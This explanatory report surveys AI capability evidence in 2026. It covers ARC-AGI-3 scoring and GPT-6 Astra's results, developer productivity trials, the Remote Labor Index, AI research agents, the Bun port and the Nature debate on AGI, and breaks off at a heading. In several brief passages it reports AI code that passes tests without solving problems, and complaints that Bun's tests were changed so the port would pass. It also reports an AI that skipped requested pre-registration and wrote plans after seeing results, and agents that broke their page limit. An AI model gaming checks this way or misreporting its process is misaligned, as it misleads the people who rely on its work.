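The baseline is the median number of actions among people who finished the level, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number of people finished. If the baseline is 20 actions, an AI that takes 30 scores $(20/30)^2 \approx 44\%$.

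| Actions the AI takes | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| 10 | 115% (maximum) |
| 20 | 100% |
| 30 | 44% |
| 40 | 25% |
| 100 | 4% |
| more than 100 | 0% |

The bottom row reflects a time-saving rule that ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the human number of actions. The top row uses the 115 percent maximum stated in the text of the technical report and in *VISTA* (2026), which tested another system on the public games, although the formula as printed would allow 132 percent ($1.15^2$).

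Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. A model that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores $(1+2+3)/15 = 40$ percent for the game. A model that finishes all five levels but takes 50 percent more actions than the baseline on each scores 44 percent. The benchmark score is the average over all games, so a model can get a middling score because it often gets stuck or because it uses too many actions to finish.

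The baseline for each level excludes people who gave up on it, so a model that scores 100 percent has matched the median finisher, who is better than the median tester. Only moves in the game count as actions. The score therefore reflects how much experience of a game a player needs, and a model can use any amount of computing power between moves without penalty.

### From half a percent to thirty

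At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50 percent, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40 percent and GPT-5.4 at 0.20 percent. A model could score about half a percent by matching the baseline on the first level in four of the 55 games and finishing no other levels.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did no better, scoring 0.43 and 0.18 percent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning records to find out why. Most often, the models identified what an action did but never worked out how to use it. In one game, Opus had identified by its fourth move that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint. But it didn't infer that it could copy the target pattern by turning the container the right way round before dipping it.

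The models also played new games as if they were familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated one as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a bat to destroy bricks, and wasted its moves on actions that would have made sense in Breakout. Sometimes a model won a level despite having the rules wrong. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that clicking teleported its character. It kept clicking in the second level, which required the player to push shapes into matching places.

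ARC Prize also found that Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently, whereas GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea and then moved on to others. In a game about mirror images, GPT-5.5 noticed the reflection but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger and Pong. ARC Prize used AI tools to find these patterns, and a person then checked them. GPT-5.5 gave no reasoning in its official run, so the reasoning described here comes from a separate run.

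Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent, and on 24 July 2026 Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebra, worked out equations for reflections by itself and solved five games that no model had solved before.

### The dispute over two settings

Five days later, OpenAI argued that the official harness had held its model back. After every action, the harness kept the model's past moves and brief notes but discarded its private reasoning. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the history could hold at most about 42 frames. In a long level, the model would lose the early moves that had shown it how the game worked.

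OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. The other, compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

This result casts some doubt on ARC Prize's reading of the earlier failures, because poor memory can look like poor reasoning in a replay. A player who can't remember why an idea seemed right is likely to drop it and start again, as GPT-5.5 did in the mirror game.

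But ARC Prize had a good reason for using a minimal harness. If engineers build their own understanding of the games into the software around a model, the score partly measures the engineers' work. A team at Duke University built a harness around three of the public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, but on another the model scored 0 with or without the harness. Nvidia later built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

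Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's complaint. In his reply, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that were built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the test. He admitted that comparisons between companies become less equal when each uses its own settings, but found this acceptable if they report the settings and costs clearly.

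OpenAI's 38.3 percent on the public games still doesn't show that its model was better than Opus 5, which got 30.2 percent on the semi-private games. The two sets differ in difficulty, and ARC Prize's own documents contradict each other about which is harder. The technical report describes the public games as easier, while the testing policy on ARC Prize's website in November 2026 describes them as harder. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games and 7.8 percent on the semi-private ones, so the public games were probably easier, at least for that model.

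### GPT-6 Astra

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. The Standard harness offers every company's model the same simple interface, and the model decides which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness adds the developer's own tools for managing memory, which for Astra meant preserved reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and the cost of each run for six levels of reasoning effort, four of which appear here with rounded costs:

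| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly affected Astra's score. Even with no reasoning effort, it scored 34 points more than at maximum effort with the Standard harness. If that setting really turns off private reasoning, the adapter had little of it to preserve, so most of the gain in the last row must have come from how the adapter handles long histories. ARC Prize's policy is to base each figure on a single run, so the small differences within the adapter column may be chance.

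With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. It wasted few moves in games it understood. Before launch, ARC Prize predicted that people would remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. It now acknowledges that Astra has passed the human standard.

The testers earned money for finishing games but not for saving moves, so they may have played less efficiently than they could have, but the models aren't told how they will be scored either. Cost is a better objection. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, compared with roughly $13 for a human attempt before bonuses. A person is still cheaper, although AI prices have fallen quickly on earlier versions of the test.

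The improvement since July is large with either harness. With the Standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 percent. A model could get 62.7 percent by finishing every level with about 26 percent more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on some games and failing on others. OpenAI's score is also higher than the 48 percent it estimates for the average tester, though that estimate comes from the public games. The popular comparison of 99.9 with 7.8 percent, which TNW admits to having published, uses scores from different harnesses.

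### Whose memory is it?

Astra scored 62.7 percent without memory between moves and 99.9 percent with it. Which score counts depends on whether that memory is part of the system that ARC Prize set out to judge. There are good arguments for including it. The human testers could remember their earlier thoughts from move to move. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), which described the benchmark before its release, lists memory among the abilities that the games would require. Customers who use Astra through OpenAI's products also get the model with its memory, so the higher score better predicts the performance they will see.

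ARC Prize defends the Standard harness by arguing that it provides all the information a player needs. Astra only has to write down what matters, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to do this. Using the same interface for every company also allows fair comparisons. If each company supplied its own memory software, outsiders could hardly tell how much of a gain came from the model rather than the software.

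A memory can reasonably be counted as part of the system if it contains nothing about the task. We would credit a person for work done with a notebook, unless a teacher had already written the solutions in it. OpenAI's two settings are like an empty notebook, because they would work the same way in a conversation about tax law. The Duke harness seems to have been closer to the teacher's notebook, as it helped greatly with one game and not at all with another. On this view, 99.9 percent is the fairer measure of whether the system can learn a new game. The lower score is a narrower but useful measure of how well Astra can explain a half-finished game to a player who has forgotten the reasoning so far.

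Besides memory, the format of the games may have held back the early models. *DiG-bench* (2026) remade five of the public games as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40 percent on the official test, cleared every level of all five, and people no longer finished in fewer steps. The copies weren't exact, because some of the original puzzles are spatial, and five games is a small sample. But the result suggests that in March 2026 at least one leading model could already discover unfamiliar rules when it could read the game easily. The near-zero scores at launch understated how well the models could learn.

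### What ARC Prize concludes

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW. The games have a narrow format, fully predictable mechanics and a definite goal at every level, so they leave out most of the messiness of the real world.

Critics could reasonably complain about this, because ARC Prize raised higher expectations in the spring. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that the foundation presented its benchmark as such a warning. But Chollet claimed at the time that a rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, and ARC Prize still says so.

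The rise was faster than Chollet expected. In February 2026, he had guessed that leading models would need about a year to saturate the test, or less if companies trained for it directly. Astra needed just over five months from the launch. It isn't clear how much such training contributed. The semi-private games differ from the public ones by design, but a company could still have trained a model on thousands of its own games that come without instructions. Chollet had already shortened his forecast for AGI in 2025, from about ten years away to about five.

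ARC Prize plans to release a new version of its benchmark roughly every year, though in late November 2026 its testing policy still listed only the first three. The foundation is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

### Learning that lasts

An ARC-AGI-3 game usually ends within minutes, and the harness keeps a model's notes only for the current game. Astra's weights don't change as it plays, so what it learns is only in the text it can see. It starts each new game with the abilities it had when its training ended. The human testers tried about nine games per session, so by the last one they had some practice at working out games of this kind.

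ARC Prize uses "continual learning" to mean carrying knowledge from one level to the next. Researchers usually use the term for something more demanding, in which a system keeps learning over months or years, retains its old skills and uses them to learn new ones faster. A new employee learns this way. After six months she knows, without being reminded, which clients pay late and which colleague to ask about the database.

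Developers have two main ways to imitate this. One is to let the model save notes and read them later, which is compaction on a larger scale. This works for facts, such as who pays late, but less well for skills such as swimming, which is hard to learn from written notes. The model also has to decide what to write down before it knows what it will need, and Astra's results with the Standard harness suggest that making this decision is harder than playing the games.

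The alternative is to keep adjusting the model's weights. In 2024, ARC contestants reached 53.5 percent on version 1 with systems that trained briefly on each puzzle's examples before answering. Ordinary language models scored about 5 percent at the time. But training on new material tends to damage old skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A mild example is the Qwen model that got worse at most other subjects after imitating mathematics solutions. Companies avoid the problem by mixing old and new material in large training runs and testing the result before release, but that process doesn't teach the model what an individual user has shown it.

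How much a lack of lasting memory matters depends on the definition of general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues would deduct up to ten points out of 100 for it, whereas someone who cares only whether the machine can do its current task might deduct nothing. Good notes may cover much of what an office needs. They seem least likely to be enough in long projects where the important knowledge is hard to put into words.

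### The data a child needs

Astra's efficiency in the games also came after an enormous amount of training. A child has heard fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to the BabyLM Challenge, a contest in training language models on little text. Meta trained its 2024 Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is more than 100,000 times as many words.

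The comparison is unfair to the models in several ways. A child also sees, touches and moves things, and can ask what a word means. A 13-year-old hasn't learned contract law, organic chemistry and forty languages, while Llama 3 learned some of each. Many of the trillions of words it trained on weren't needed to learn grammar. The best entry in the first BabyLM contest, in 2023, trained on no more than 100 million words and beat models trained on trillions of words in the organisers' tests, though it went over the same text many times.

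Some researchers compare what people inherit from evolution to pre-training. But the human genome has about three billion letters, each worth two bits, so it can hold less than one gigabyte, which is far too little to store the contents of a library. It could hold a very good method of learning, and if it does, machines still lack that method.

The ARC puzzles offer a small test of how well a model can do without internet text. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch on about a thousand puzzles, including the examples, but not the answers, from the puzzles it would be tested on. Training took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The model scored 44 percent, compared with GPT-4o's 5 percent, so a machine doesn't always need more data to learn a new rule. But it solved only 7 percent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. Like Cognizant's model, it was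 cheap to train but didn't get far beyond the kind of puzzle its designer had in mind.

### Sutskever's claim

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and learns every known technique, and the other practises for 100 hours and still does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student, because companies train them on so many problems like those in the tests.

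He also anticipated the reply that evolution prepared people to learn. Evolution may explain why children see and walk so well, but our ancestors never needed to program computers. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours of practice. If people learn even new kinds of skill quickly and reliably, they probably have a better way of learning, not just better preparation.

The failures of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in spring 2026 seemed to support him. So did the Go programs that learned to defend against one ring but lost to the next, and the experiments in which training on mathematics improved one model's performance in other subjects and worsened another's. In each case, the system learned something more specific than a person would have.

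Astra's results count against the claim in its broadest form. The model wasn't told the rules of the games, yet on 96 percent of levels it needed less experience than the median person who finished. If generalising means picking up an unfamiliar task from a few observations, a machine has now done it better than people in one kind of environment. One possible reply, based on Sutskever's example of two students, is that Astra may have practised on so many games that these were hardly unfamiliar. Outsiders can't check this, because OpenAI doesn't publish its training data.

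His claim holds up better for training than for how a trained model handles a new problem. Training a model that can learn a small game in few moves took vastly more text than any person could read. The teenager's ten hours behind the wheel permanently change how she drives, but the model can't store what it learned from the game in its weights.

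## Do high scores carry over to open-ended work?

Every level of an ARC-AGI-3 game has a definite goal, and the software detects at once whether the player has reached it. Paid work seldom has such a definite goal or such immediate feedback. A client who asks an architect to redesign her bathroom has wishes she never wrote down, and she judges the drawings by whether she likes them. She may not find out for a year that the shower floods the hallway. The architect also has to decide which of the client's wishes matter most and when the design is good enough to send.

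Work is open-ended to the extent that it has these features. They also make the work hard to verify, so it seldom becomes a benchmark. To find out how well AI does open-ended work, researchers have compared test scores with the judgments of people who would have to use the output.

### Code that passes its tests

The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified counts a fix as correct if it passes hidden tests. Real open-source projects are stricter, because a maintainer (someone responsible for the project) reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the official code.

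METR (2026) asked four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 fixes by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had merged years earlier, and METR did not tell them which fixes came from people.

The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human fixes, so their verdicts were noisy. To correct for this, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34 percent would become 50 percent. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests, and roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

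Some of the rejected fixes were merely verbose or ignored the project's style. Others broke unrelated code or passed the tests without solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 got hardly any more fixes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about style.

OpenAI's audit faulted the same benchmark for rejecting correct solutions, whereas METR found it too lenient. OpenAI points out that programmers wrote these tests to check one specific change, often after a long discussion with maintainers. Both findings can be right, because such a test can reject a good solution that uses a different approach and still accept clumsy code.

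METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt, while a human contributor can usually revise a change after a maintainer criticises it. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections.

### Developers with and without AI

METR ran a randomised trial from February to June 2025 to measure whether AI saves developers time even when its work needs fixing. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do anyway, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). Most experts had expected AI to help, because the best models at the time could solve 40 to 52 percent of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

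This result applies to the AI tools of early 2025, though people still cite it as evidence that AI slows programmers down. METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported on it in February 2026. Ten developers from the original trial now took 18 percent less time with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). The 47 new developers took 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more).

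METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they did not submit certain tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but AI only two.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 5 percent of the time on eight of them and 90 percent on the other two, for a total of 22 of the 100 hours. If he leaves those two tasks out of the trial, it will measure a saving of 5 percent instead of 22 percent.

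*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a saving of 6 percent overall, but 12 percent on tasks where the developers had predicted a large benefit. This supports METR's suspicion that AI helped most on the missing tasks, but it doesn't establish how large the true saving was.

### From more code to more software

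Observational data cover far more people and newer tools. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier and compared their later activity. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents, models that carry out many steps by themselves.

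| Output | Level after adopting all the tools (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent, while releases rose by 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code, decide what goes into the next version and launch it, and AI has sped up those stages much less.

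They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with a single human stage and equal weights, output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3},$$

where $X$ is the amount of code, $H$ is human effort and the exponent comes from $1 - 1/0.25 = -3$. If both start at 1, output is 1. With 2.8 times as much code and the same human effort, output rises to 1.24. With unlimited code it would reach only 1.26, so nearly all the benefit has arrived by the time code has tripled.

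Users may have gained even less. The number of new apps grew in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the marketplaces. The extra apps may be of poor quality, or people may need longer to find them. The study does not cover software that companies build for internal use, where the benefits could be larger.

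AI companies may be getting more out of their own tools. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that coding agents alone more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, though some of his colleagues disagree. He accounts for the parts of research that aren't coding, but assumes that a line of code is as valuable as it used to be. Demirer and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that assumption, since lines of code rose far more than anything else they measured.

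Epoch AI asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced developer would need, without AI, to reproduce each change to OpenAI's coding tool Codex, a method meant to avoid counting lines of code. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced an estimated 24 hours' worth of work or more. If the estimates are roughly right, some engineers have become much faster, though they still choose what to build.

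### Freelance projects

In the developer studies, people and AI worked together, so we can't tell how much AI could have done alone. The Remote Labor Index measures this. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including product models, floor plans, animated videos, music and data analysis. The median project took its freelancer 11.5 hours. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work.

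In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

When Mazeika et al. introduced the benchmark in October 2025, the best agent's rate was 2.5 percent, or 6 of 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (2026) gives the latest rates as 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. If we treat the projects as a random sample of such work, Fable 5's true rate is probably between 11 and 20 percent.

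The best success rate rose sixfold in under eight months, but AI still failed more than four projects in five. Success rates were no lower on projects that had taken freelancers longer. Models could finish some digital art or programming work in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a fast-moving game.

The center also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge that it had adjusted to match human verdicts on earlier models. The judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, two to three times as many as people did. One of GPT-5.5's failures shows why. A client wanted a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of the design. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude 3D model that didn't match it. To notice the mismatch, the judge would have had to open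 the 3D model in design software and look at it from several sides, which current AI systems find difficult. A company that trained its agents with such a judge would reward them for attractive pictures.

Even a perfect score on the index would leave much of a freelancer's job untested. The index excludes work that involves talking to the client, and *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes its projects as well defined and fairly self-contained compared with the work in most digital professions.

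### Research without an answer key

A research question can be much less well defined than a floor plan, because the researcher has to decide what counts as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

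An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on model use, extra money for computing and full access to the web. The papers weren't public, so the agent couldn't find them online. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering without human help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. Most of the collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The original authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own.

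The agents went wrong when those ideas ran into difficulty. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches to detecting unfamiliar data and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, after small tests. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work, a conclusion one reviewer called "a huge leap".

Both agents could consult AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, rather than running the better experiment they needed. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

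Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders may also have preferred their own approaches. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But some of the failures don't depend on taste. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, although the agents' instructions set a limit of nine, and NeurIPS would have rejected them for that alone.

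### A million lines in eleven days

The most impressive example on the other side is the translation of Bun, a set of tools for building and running JavaScript programs. Bun had 535,496 lines of code in a language called Zig, and it suffered from crashes and memory errors. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted it in Rust, a language that catches many such errors before a program runs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), he estimates that a small team would have needed a full year. He did it in 11 days in May 2026 with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5* puts the cost at about $165,000. Sumner discloses in his account that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him.

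He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Bun's Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust version and two others looked for mistakes. When dozens of copies began to undo one another's work, he changed their instructions. He spent most of the 11 days reading the output, looking for problems and adjusting the process.

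The port was enormous but hardly open-ended. The old program already defined how the new one should behave, and Bun had a test suite with a million checks that worked for either language. The task was therefore unusually easy to verify, which makes it better evidence for Wei's prediction than for the claim that AI can do open-ended work. Sumner made the decisions that the tests couldn't check, such as whether to port Bun at all and whether to translate everything at once.

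People still argued about the Rust version's quality despite the test results. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* (2026) reports complaints that some tests had been changed so the Rust version would pass, and that users were finding faults the Zig version didn't have. Bun's developers replied that the existing tests passed on every supported system. By July, Willison (2026) had found evidence that Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code, was running on the new version, so the company trusted it with an important product.

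Other users waited longer for a stable release. Piirainen lists a series of missed dates, beginning with 7 July, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*. Bun (2026) released the version on 20 August, 108 days after the port began. It included many other changes, so we can't attribute the whole delay to the port. Still, the 11 days cover only the translation, and Demirer and colleagues would predict that the later stages take much of the time.

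### Mollick's "Jagged AGI"

In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, tested Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks with much vaguer goals and described the results in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. He judged that the model "almost" met this definition, and called it "Jagged AGI" because it still fell well behind people on important parts of many tasks.

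Mollick found little to criticise on some tasks. Fable turned a small keyboard with a few lights into a game console on the first attempt, without public instructions, and wrote six games for it. He also told it to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take him no more than 20 minutes a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which public projects are coming up. It read the agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed to get this plan from a team of MBA students. He stopped before the launch, so nobody knows whether Fable could have run the business.

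Fable fell short in taste, judgment and editing. When asked for a website recreating a famously hard literature course, it first produced an accurate but dull version, then a childish game. It could fix each problem within minutes of being told about it, but hadn't identified any of them itself.

Fable also wrote a research paper on what happens when governments change the fee for registering a company. Registrations rose by about 17 percent when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17 percent when the United Kingdom raised its fee from £12 to £50. Mollick thought the design clever and the work better than he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But the paper was 182 pages long, because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had asked Fable to register its plans in advance, but it did not, and it wrote some of them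 after seeing earlier results. No person has fully checked the findings.

In these trials, Mollick chose the tasks, judged most of the results himself and had no human experts do the same work for comparison. But he used a newer model than any of the larger studies did, and the research paper suggests real progress since Kirgis and colleagues' experiment. Fable found an interesting question and a good way to study it, though it still responded to criticism by adding material.

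### Ability, context, tools or organisations?

The models may lack an ability that open-ended work requires. They might also lack context or good tools, or organisations might be slow to adapt. More than one of these explanations could be true, but some fit particular findings much better than others.

Poor tools are unlikely to explain the research failures. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw most of the same problems. This agent did find better data, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly. On the Remote Labor Index, tools and models improved together, so we can't say how much each contributed to the rise from 2.5 percent. But Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 worked in the same harness with the same professional software, and Fable's rate was almost twice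 as high. Fable also had a larger budget per project because it costs more to run, but most of the difference in rates probably comes from the model.

Missing context better explains why maintainers rejected some of the models' code. Some of a project's standards are unwritten, and newcomers learn them from reviews, which the models never received. Missing context may also help explain why OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did well on GDPval's professional tasks but completed only about 2.5 percent of the freelance projects. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* points out that GDPval describes each task in detail, whereas the freelance briefs leave much unstated.

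But missing context can't account for all of that difference. Among the failed projects at the index's launch, 36 percent were incomplete and 18 percent had technical faults such as corrupt or empty files. Any client wants a complete video that plays, so a lack of inside knowledge doesn't explain these failures. The projects also involve far more video and 3D design than GDPval does, and models are weak at both. Missing context also doesn't explain why the research agents broke the page limit, which was in their instructions.

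Slow organisations could explain why 2.8 times as many commits led to only 1.3 times as many releases, but not the failed freelance projects or the rejected papers, where the agent's work didn't have to pass through an organisation. Even in software companies, the human bottleneck may partly reflect a weakness of the models, because a careful company has to keep its reviewers if half of the fixes that pass the tests aren't fit to merge.

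The remaining explanation is a missing ability. The evidence suggests that models often fail to recognize when their work isn't good enough, or recognize it and respond badly. The research agents responded to accurate criticism by adding caveats. Fable 5.2 produced a dull website and didn't recognize that it was dull. Mollick reasonably wonders whether he had failed to specify what he wanted, but an experienced web designer would probably have known that he didn't want to bore his readers.

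Nearly all of these results come from models that newer ones have replaced. The newest model in the merge study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Kirgis and colleagues used Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and couldn't test Fable 5 because Anthropic had deliberately limited that model's abilities in AI research. The published freelance results stop at Fable 5, and the rate was rising so fast that 15.8 percent is probably too low for the models of November 2026.

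Comparisons within a study should stay useful longer than the scores themselves, because they show which parts of the work are harder for AI. For example, agents that could run hundreds of experiments could not choose the right ones, and the same fixes did worse when maintainers judged them than when automatic tests did. Evidence on the latest models is still limited, and consists mainly of Mollick's trials, the low scores on GDPx, and the failures in Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work.

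## Has general intelligence already arrived?

*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), an essay in *Nature* by two philosophers, a linguist and a computer scientist, answers yes. It was written seven months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Critics replied in the same journal that the essay mistakes high scores for intelligence. Both sides knew much the same test results, so part of the dispute must be about what "intelligence" means.

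### The argument that it has

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that a generally intelligent system can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can. They admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but they think people can recognise clear cases without one. For example, humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't.

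We judge other people's intelligence by their conversation and the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues want us to judge machines the same way. They think no single test is decisive, but evidence accumulates. According to Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, they sort this evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues hold that leading models have already met the first two, and that the third can't be a requirement for general intelligence because so few humans meet it.

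This is a better argument than the one from scores. It requires only one system with roughly human breadth, which need not beat the best humans at anything. It also includes a fair challenge to critics. If a stranger discussed physics, translated a menu and found the mistake in our tax return during a train journey, we would credit her with general intelligence, and models have done far more than that.

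In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Noema, 2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made a related comparison between current AI models and the ENIAC of 1945. The ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but it was already a general-purpose computer, and later machines improved on its speed and memory. On this view, we should expect the first general intelligence to make plenty of mistakes.

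Chen and colleagues also answer common objections to calling models intelligent. They argue that a system can be intelligent even if it seldom acts without being given a task, since an oracle like the one at Delphi would be intelligent if it answered every question accurately. Nor do they think intelligence depends on moving about, because Stephen Hawking dealt with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. In their view, a system has a model of the world if it can predict what would happen if circumstances were different. Models confidently state falsehoods, but people often do the same with false memories. Models also need an enormous amount of text to learn, but slow learning doesn't make the resulting ability any worse, they argue, because a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a year.

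In the comments on Daily Nous, Daniel Story points out that the essay defines AGI by what humans can do and then dismisses physical tasks as a human bias. The essay could avoid this by limiting its definition to non-physical tasks, as Levels of AGI does. The answer about the chess master has a deeper problem. How long someone took to learn chess doesn't affect how well she plays now, but general intelligence includes tasks that nobody prepared for, and someone who needs ten years to learn a new task will perform worse than a faster learner for most of that time.

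Will Conner, another commenter, objects to the oracle. He finds it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in response to new situations, and he thinks Chen and colleagues offer little argument against this. His objection matters even when a person sets the overall task. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were given a question to answer, but they failed largely because they didn't change course sensibly when their first ideas ran into trouble.

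### The argument that it hasn't

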